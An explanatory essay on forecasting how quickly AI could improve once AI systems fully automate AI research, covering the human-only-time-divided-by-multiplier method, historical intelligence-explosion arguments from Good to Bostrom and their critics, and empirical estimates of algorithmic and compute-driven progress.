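# Estimating the speed of AI-driven AI progress from the record of human-driven progress

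## What is being estimated, and how does the calculation work?

AI companies use AI systems to help build better ones, and forecasters want to know how fast AI would improve if AI systems did all of the research. Nobody can observe this yet, because people still direct the work. Forecasters therefore often start from the progress that human researchers have already made. They estimate how long humans would need for a particular advance and how many times faster the work would go if AI systems did it, then divide the first number by the second.

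Expectations differ widely. The case for rapid progress in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing for policymakers, begins with the size of the workforce. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions, so progress that now takes years might take months or less. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts the theory that AI would surge to superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days". On his reading of the data, the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

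### How AI improves today

AI research runs in a loop. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, described forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Implementing ideas took longer than coming up with them. For instance, a team might suspect that a change in a model's design would let it learn more from the same text. To test this, the team writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes how a company tries ideas on very small models, tests the promising ones at larger scale, and eventually includes those that still work in its main training run. The loop also depends on plenty of less glamorous work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories,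 including keeping large clusters of chips working and rescuing training runs that go wrong.

AI research and development needs computing power, or compute. *Experiment compute* is the compute used to test research ideas, rather than to train released models or answer customers' requests. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it went into the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the pattern matters because a vastly larger research workforce would still have to share the available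 chips.

AI improves when developers use more compute and when they make *software progress*, meaning gains from better algorithms, data and training methods. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures those gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with a third of the compute triples algorithmic efficiency. One simple measure uses the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper reports that algorithmic efficiency, measured this way, rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A fuller measure would also cover what models can do with their skill at prediction.

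*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency raises its effective compute sixfold. Forecasters often convert such gains into *years of progress*, where one year is the advance that AI made in a typical recent calendar year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, a year of progress is based on the pace of 2020 to 2024 and corresponds to a tenfold rise in effective compute. Forethought assumes that half of the recent progress came from compute and half from software, so fitting three years of progress into one year without additional compute would take six years' worth of software progress. A claim about "years of progress" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster states whether the years include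 the contribution of new chips.

### The question

*Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AI systems can do all the research work that humans do at an AI company. In Forethought's concrete version, thirty AI systems replace each researcher, and each system is as capable as that person and thinks thirty times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may not automate research even once they can, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

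The point may be hard to recognise when it comes. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It concedes that the ratings are subjective and that AI systems may not need to do every task on the list. For example, they might have better ways to share information than writing memos.

The aim is to estimate how long it would take to get from AI systems that have reached full automation to some much more capable system: days, months, years or decades. Forecasters often estimate this for software alone and hold compute fixed. The reason, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, is that a company can apply a better algorithm to training almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. If progress with fixed compute were very fast, the result would be a *software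 intelligence explosion*, a period of rapid AI progress that AI causes by improving AI software, without needing more chips.

### The formula

The basic calculation is a division:

**calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier**

*Human-only time* is how long human researchers, without AI help, would need to get from one level of AI capability to another. This situation will probably never occur. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that people have an AI system that codes better than any human, and must develop one that also matches the best human researchers, without using the first to speed up the work. The number of researchers and the supply of hardware stay the same, and nobody may train a model with more compute than the first system took.

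The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI software improves when AI does or assists the research than when humans work alone. If one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. In the human-only case, Kokotajlo and Lifland still allow researchers to run experiments on AI models and generate training data with them, but not to have AI choose the experiments or write the code.

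An advance that would take human researchers ten years would take one year at a constant multiplier of 10, five years at a multiplier of 2, and about five weeks at a multiplier of 100. Because both inputs are uncertain, the calendar time is more uncertain than either. If the human-only time could be anywhere from 5 to 20 years and the multiplier anywhere from 5 to 20, the calendar time could be anywhere from three months to four years.

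Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland count that difficulty in the human-only time and not in the multiplier, so a forecaster who also lowered the multiplier for it would count it twice. The human-only time and the multiplier also have to refer to the same human workforce, but their definitions do not quite match. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the number of researchers fixed when they estimate human-only time, but they define the multiplier against a human workforce that keeps growing at its past rate. This mismatch makes little difference over a few months but could make a great deal over a decade.

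A constant multiplier is in any case unlikely, because the AI systems that do the research get better as the research succeeds. The general form cuts the advance into small pieces and adds up the time that each one takes:

**calendar time = sum of (each piece of human-only time ÷ the multiplier in force at that moment)**

As the pieces get smaller, the sum approaches the integral T = ∫₀ᴴ dh / m(h). Here T is the calendar time, H is the total human-only time, and m(h) is the multiplier once AI has made h human-only years of progress.

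Suppose the multiplier is 5 for the first five of ten human-only years and 20 for the other five. The first half takes a year and the second takes three months, for a total of 1.25 years. Dividing ten by the average multiplier of 12.5 would give 0.8 years, which is too short because most of the calendar time passes at the lower multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid such a sudden jump by letting the multiplier rise exponentially between milestones. If it rises from 5 to 20 by the same percentage with each human-only year, the ten years take about 1.08 calendar years.

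If the multiplier started at 10 and doubled after every human-only year, successive years of human work would take a tenth of a calendar year, a twentieth, a fortieth and so on. Even an unlimited number of them would fit into a fifth of a year. Software cannot improve without limit, so Forethought's model includes a ceiling, and progress slows as software approaches it.

Progress can therefore be fast without accelerating. A steady multiplier of 10 would keep AI advancing ten times as fast as humans alone could advance it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds in a formal model that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can start to amplify its own improvements before anyone sees an acceleration. The usual term, *recursive self-improvement*, blurs the distinction between fast and accelerating progress. According to METR, which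 assesses risks from frontier AI, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues prefer *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their models, fully automating research does not guarantee such acceleration.

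### Four assumptions

The result of the division depends on four assumptions.

1. Past progress is a usable unit. Researchers made their earlier advances while staff and compute were both growing, so if a fixed staff with fixed hardware would need much longer for the next advance, the true calendar time is longer than the estimate; if the record contains delays that had little to do with research, it is shorter.

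2. Added research labour speeds progress up. Economists measure such a link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, and at a constant elasticity of 0.5 a hundred times more labour makes progress only ten times faster. If a shortage of experiment compute pushes the elasticity below what the forecaster assumed, the multiplier falls and the advance takes longer.

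3. Returns do not fall too fast. *Returns to research*, or r, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and with fully automated research progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r drops faster than the forecaster expected, later improvements cost more effort and the estimate lengthens; if it holds up better, the estimate shortens.

4. No fixed delay dominates. *Generation time* is the calendar time for one trip round the loop from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build, and some of it may be waiting that no amount of thinking can shorten. Such a delay can only lengthen the estimate: add six months of unavoidable waiting to an advance of ten human-only years at a multiplier of 100, and it takes about seven months instead of five weeks.

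Some testimony supports the worry about delay. The researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time experiments take to run would constrain progress even if cognitive labour were abundant, though they also thought AI could get more out of each experiment.

Some progress may also be impossible to measure in human years. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI systems might eventually make discoveries that human civilisation would never have made. The human-only time for such a discovery is infinite, and so is the multiplier, so dividing one by the other gives no answer. They say they are not sure how to handle this case. The problem does not arise for advances that humans would plausibly have reached within a few decades, which is a reason to trust the method more for the early steps after automation than for the distant ones.

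### When automation arrives

Forecasters call the question of when full automation will arrive *timelines*, and the speed of what follows *takeoff*. The calculation described here does not estimate timelines. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates only the time until AI can automate coding or research, not the time from there to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and estimate only what comes after.

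The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes two separate predictions in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He also claims that automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A reader could accept the first prediction and still think that progress afterwards will continue at much the same pace as before.

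Forecasts of when full automation will arrive also change for reasons separate from the speed of progress afterwards. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Its simulations of the period after full automation still ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more compute is available.

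The two questions are linked in one respect, because takeoff could be slower if AI contributes more each year until research is fully automated than if full automation arrives suddenly. AI systems that fall short of full automation can already find some of the easier improvements, and Forethought warns that this would leave fewer of them for the fully automated researchers who come later.

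## What did the earliest versions of the argument assume?

The first well-known statement of the idea that AI could speed up its own development is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Boys Who Cried AI's *SuperintelligenceRecord*, an online register of AI predictions, quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He did not say how long the explosion would then take.

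His premises do not guarantee an explosion either. If every machine designed a better one, but each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements would never total more than twice the first, however many generations followed. Later writers had to say how large each improvement would be and how long it would take.

### Solomonoff's equations

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, put numbers on the process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that people would eventually build about ten thousand machines with roughly human problem-solving ability, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists. He argued that with twice as many researchers, the cost would halve every two years.

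His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new machine researchers. A is a constant, set at about 0.173 so that the cost of computing halves every four years if the community stays at its original size. In the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same money add more researchers. In the second, more researchers make the cost of computing fall faster. Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and for any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date.

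The date at which the equations reach infinity depends on annual spending. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community, that date would be about four and a half years away. At a tenth of that spending it would take eleven years, and at a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case. Even that growth required computing costs to keep falling through technologies that nobody had yet discovered, for which he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

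### Moore's law in subjective time

The best-known version is simpler, and was first circulated in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens with the question of what happens when computer-based AIs do the research. The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which Yudkowsky read as a doubling of computing speed. In a passage quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he restates the law as a doubling of speed every two years of work, and therefore every two *subjective* years of work. Subjective time is time as the researcher experiences it, so a mind that runs twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

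Once AI systems match human researchers, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The first ten doublings take all but about a day and a half of the four years. The calculation divides the time humans alone would need by a multiplier equal to the speed of the computers. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the total would be 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

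Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues for measuring progress in subjective time because engineers cause the progress, so faster engineers should cause faster progress. He recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

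The historical record cannot show whether progress depends on calendar time or on researchers' subjective time. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a curve that doubles every two calendar years also doubles every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, concedes this and argues instead from what we know about causes. He also distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guesses that giving staff at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years in the future might shorten an 18-month doubling by a month or so. If the staff were software, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

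In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats the scenario as an illustration. He notes that he was seventeen when he used to ask the question about Moore's law, and that he no longer expects the law to matter much. He expects better algorithms to contribute more, and thinks an AI would sooner spread onto existing hardware than wait for new chips. He keeps the qualitative claim that research should go substantially faster if researchers could use their gains to improve their own thinking. His estimate of the time from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence had widened to anywhere from seconds to years.

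### Does each doubling take the same amount of thinking?

The series sums to four years only if every doubling takes two subjective years of work by the same number of researchers. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) told Yudkowsky that he would need a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

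*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) later measured the research behind Moore's law and found that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker. Between 1971 and 2014 this measure of effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year, while density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year. Yudkowsky's premise is therefore false for chips, because each doubling needed about 15 per cent more work than the one before.

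That correction lengthens the series without breaking it. The second doubling takes 15 per cent more work, but the researchers are twice as fast, so it lasts about 1.15 years instead of one. Each later step lasts about 57 per cent as long as its predecessor, and the total comes to 4.7 years. The other measures of research effort that Bloom and colleagues tried give similar totals:

| Measure of research effort | Growth in effort per year | Extra work for each doubling | Sum of the series |
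|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, as Yudkowsky assumed | 0% | none | 4.0 years |
| Narrow count of semiconductor research | 4.8% | 10% | 4.4 years |
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 15% | 4.7 years |
| Intel alone | 13.6% | 31% | 5.8 years |
| Break-even case | 35% | 100% | no finite sum |

The series would fail to converge only if effort had grown as fast as density, because each doubling of speed would then be fully offset by a doubling of difficulty. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects to the paper's gloomy title, arguing that a 25-fold rise in researchers was hardly surprising when chips had become 32 million times as dense. In the terms already used for software, the main estimate implies an r of about 5, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. Software may have different returns from chips, so we can't assume this figure applies to AI research.

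But Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, and more transistors do not always mean more speed. Yudkowsky notes that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps fell off its old trend in 2004. Denser chips might therefore give a company more AI researchers instead of faster ones, and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, one of the checks by Bloom and colleagues raises the number of researchers to the power of ¾, so that doubling the staff raises output by about 68 per cent. On that assumption the series still converges, to about 5.9 years, because the same discount applies to the extra researchers the chip industry hired in the past.

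### Factories and equipment

Faster thinking speeds up the researchers' part of the work, but it does not make a chip factory run faster. The research spending in the test above paid for laboratory equipment as well as salaries, and the calculation treats a dollar of either as research labour. *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids the problem by assuming that robots and sensors are fast and that everyone else, including the people who buy the chips and finance the factories, runs on the same chips as the engineers.

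The result depends on that stipulation. Suppose that each doubling also requires six months of building and testing that nobody can shorten. Ten doublings would then take nine years instead of four, and later ones would still take just over six months each. That is almost four times the pace of Moore's law, but the pace would stay finite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2022), a philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, makes a related point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.

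Equipment limits research more often in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are the scarce resource there. At telescopes and particle accelerators, every minute of machine time is booked, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for the telescope. He accepts that slow equipment could delay an intelligence explosion, but argues that a capable AI would use thought alone to find faster ways of building things, for example by designing proteins and ordering them from laboratories. That makes the speed of the explosion depend on a manufacturing technology that did not exist when he wrote.

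### From faster machines to smarter ones

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they work ever faster. He argues for an intelligence explosion but does not require it to be fast. His summary of the conclusion (Chalmers, 2012) is that superintelligent systems will arrive "within centuries" unless something specific prevents them.

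Chalmers's case rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by noting that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and he doubts that the gap between Turing and an average designer was small. The example shows that design ability can have large returns at one moment, but it gives no evidence that the returns stay high over many generations of machines, as an intelligence explosion requires.

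Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as design effort, weighted by quality, divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. As *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth if the system's contribution to design effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

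Bostrom took the second case and assumed, based on Moore's law, that intelligence would double every 18 months under constant human effort. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the system initially contributes as much as its human developers, and its contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence while theirs stays constant. Bostrom thought a takeoff was highly likely to be either fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years.

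Thorstad rejects both historical assumptions. Research effort on chips was not constant, as the 18-fold rise shows, and Bostrom acknowledged that the resources going into chips had risen. Thorstad also sees little reason to equate computing power with intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He also warns against extending accelerating curves. A 1960 model closely fitted such a curve to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

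His objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it first appears. He argues that even a modest rise in difficulty becomes very large over many cycles of improvement, but the gains compound too. At the rates that Bloom and colleagues measured, after ten doublings the next one takes about four times as much work as the first, but the machines are about a thousand times as fast. The objection about intelligence is harder to answer. An AI system that runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking in a year, but nobody knows how much better a system with twice the computing power would be at research.

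### What chess suggests

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the strength of chess programs since the 1980s. He used the Elo rating, a common scale of skill on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially over this period, yet ratings rose in a nearly straight line. If designing AI systems works the same way, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it would have risen roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he says nobody can know for sure.

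The straight line looks more or less discouraging depending on the scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a program whose rating climbs in a straight line has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Neither Elo nor odds measures how quickly a program could design its successor. Chess shows that exponential growth in inputs can look linear in one reasonable measure of output. That refutes Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't establish that AI research behaves the same way.

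Chess also illustrates how much software can improve without new factories or more powerful hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that was rated about 500 points higher while running on roughly a fifth of the computing power.

### Hanson's appeal to history

Hanson's broader objection, made in 2008 blog posts that Yudkowsky quotes at length, is that people who imagine a future event in detail underestimate how quickly their errors accumulate. He argues that they should look at similar past events instead. He counts perhaps four past jumps to a faster growth rate, which came with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he infers that another jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, compared with about every fifteen years now.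 Hanson therefore also expects enormous acceleration, but he expects it to come from the whole economy, chiefly through software copies of human minds. He distrusts theories built on quantities that nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky replies that everyone who consults history picks a different history. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a commenter on an online forum chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once governments tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend can likewise fail when its causes change, and Moore's law depended on human engineers. Yudkowsky concedes, however, that complicated causal models are hard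 to fit to limited data.

For chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues partly satisfy both men because they relate progress to the amount of research done instead of to time passed. A forecast about AI needs the same kind of figures for the years when humans did the AI research.

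## What does a year of human-led AI progress consist of?

Forecasters who measure AI progress in years usually have a series of OpenAI models in mind. Forethought points out that three years passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three between GPT-3.5 and o3, which reasons at length before it answers. "Three years of progress" therefore means a jump of roughly that size. The comparison is easy to picture, but it does not show whether the two jumps were equally large or how much work and hardware went into them.

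### Measuring a year

At Forethought's rate of tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises a thousandfold in three years of progress and a millionfold in six. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise might bring a thousand times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. Translating effective compute into capabilities is largely guesswork, because effective compute measures what goes into training and not what the trained system can do.

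The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results instead. It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, into a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They also compare models trained with different amounts of compute and find a slope equivalent to about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in compute. If better algorithms raise scores as much as extra compute does, 15 points corresponds to one of Forethought's years.

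METR defines an AI system's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the horizon for software tasks doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, it grows 3.3-fold in a year and 35-fold in three years.

### Which years are typical?

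How much progress a year represents depends on which years the forecaster averages. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, estimates that the best index score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. Without dates, a forecast of "three years of progress" could therefore mean about 45 points at the newer pace or about 24 at the older one.

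The choice of window also affects the conversion between measures. At 15 points a year, the index is consistent with tenfold annual growth in effective compute. At the older pace of about 8 points, the same conversion gives 3.4-fold growth, yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The conversion therefore cannot be right for both periods. The slope may overstate the effect of compute by including gains from better algorithms, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms.

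The recent period also includes the arrival of reasoning models such as o3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute for a model's initial training, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A baseline that includes this gain is too high if the gain was a one-off, but leaving it out would underestimate progress if researchers find something comparable again.

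More recent years raise a different problem because AI helped with the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs of this help in the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors completed very-high-effort pieces of code rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not conclusively above zero when Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Years up to 2024 can therefore count as human-driven, but 2026 probably cannot. The index began to accelerate before these tools appeared, so they cannot have caused the start of the acceleration.

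A forecaster who uses an AI-assisted year as the unit has to adjust the progress multiplier to match. Suppose AI tools made last year's software progress 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would have managed, and a future system makes progress 15 times as fast as humans alone. Progress would then be ten times as fast as it was last year. Dividing the number of AI-assisted years by 15 instead of 10 would make the calendar time a third too short.

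### How fast has software improved?

Researchers usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency, which they don't observe directly, as the improvement that extra compute does not explain. The estimate therefore depends on the models, the tests and the assumed effect of compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

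*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses about fourfold a year, and the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggest about threefold. Their agreement supports the figure less than it seems to, because Amodei's number is only a guess and prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it.

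The statistical model also has the known fault of assuming that every developer has equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. He still thinks gains of several times a year are likely, partly because different approaches all suggest such rates are possible.

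Whitfill and colleagues reach 3.5-fold a year by another route. They looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers used nearly the same methods for every model but different amounts of compute. Comparisons within a family show how far compute alone raises the time horizon. Their framework relates the growth rates as follows:

**growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

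Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Once γ and the growth of compute are known, any growth in the time horizon that isn't due to compute must come from algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from its parts. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, added published estimates for some others, and extrapolated the results to the larger training runs of 2023. They got a total gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000 times from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, errors in their extrapolation and many small improvements they did not test could explain the gap. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

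The highest estimates include *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Ho's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model.

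That method measures how little compute later developers need to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached. They can catch up through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. But a developer cannot distil a model that does not exist yet, so catching up with little compute is poor evidence of how fast the best models improve. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast gains, so distillation is not the whole explanation.

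Much of what these estimates call algorithmic progress may be better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design between 2019 and 2025 with changes in public training data. The early dataset held about 9 billion tokens (fragments of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later ones draw on the whole internet, and their makers train separate models to pick out the most useful text. Most of the progress up to 2024 came from the data, on what the article calls a naive interpretation.

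Better data can also be expensive. Ho mentions that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A past year of software progress therefore included large purchases as well as research. Automated researchers would have to buy similar data, produce it themselves or find a way to need less.

Even with an agreed estimate, choosing the unit of progress takes judgement. Forethought starts from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortens this to six months to allow for post-training. It then shortens the doubling time to three months, because it counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI system. A more capable system is worth more than a second copy of the old one, so software doubles more often under this definition than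 training efficiency does.

### Growing staff and growing hardware

AI companies achieved these gains while expanding very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, staff would grow 8- to 27-fold in three years, and chips about 36-fold. The staff figures include people who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Even so, a late year in the record contains much more research effort than an early one.

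Suppose a company starts with 1,000 researchers and doubles the number every year. Over three years it gets 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 7,000 researcher-years of work. A company that stayed at 1,000 researchers would need seven years to do as much, or thirteen years if the first company had tripled its staff every year instead.

These figures overstate the difference because they don't account for duplicated work. Forethought adjusts for this by raising the number of parallel workers to the power of 0.6. The company with a constant staff would then need about five years to match three years of doubling and about seven to match three years of tripling. The calculation still leaves out hardware. If the growing company also had more chips for experiments every year, the company with a constant staff would fall further behind.

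Forecasters also use these growth rates to estimate r, the returns to research.

### From total years to software years

Forethought's conversion of three total years into six software years follows from its equal split between compute and software. A tenfold year is then a 3.2-fold rise in each, so software alone needs six years to supply a thousandfold rise. In general:

**software years = total years ÷ software's share of past growth**

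The share refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count as equal steps. Half is a convenient assumption, and the true share could easily be lower or higher. Ho and colleagues found that compute contributed more than algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The table applies each estimate of software progress, assuming that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year. The last column shows how long software progress alone would take to raise effective compute a thousandfold.

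| Estimate | Software gain per year | Software's share of growth | Software years in three total years | Software years for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 24% | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 33% | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 41% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Forethought's equal split | 3.2× | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 45% | 6.6 | 5.5 |
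| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10× | 60% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16–60× | 65–73% | 4.1–4.6 | 1.7–2.5 |

(Forethought's row uses its own assumption that compute also grew 3.2-fold.)

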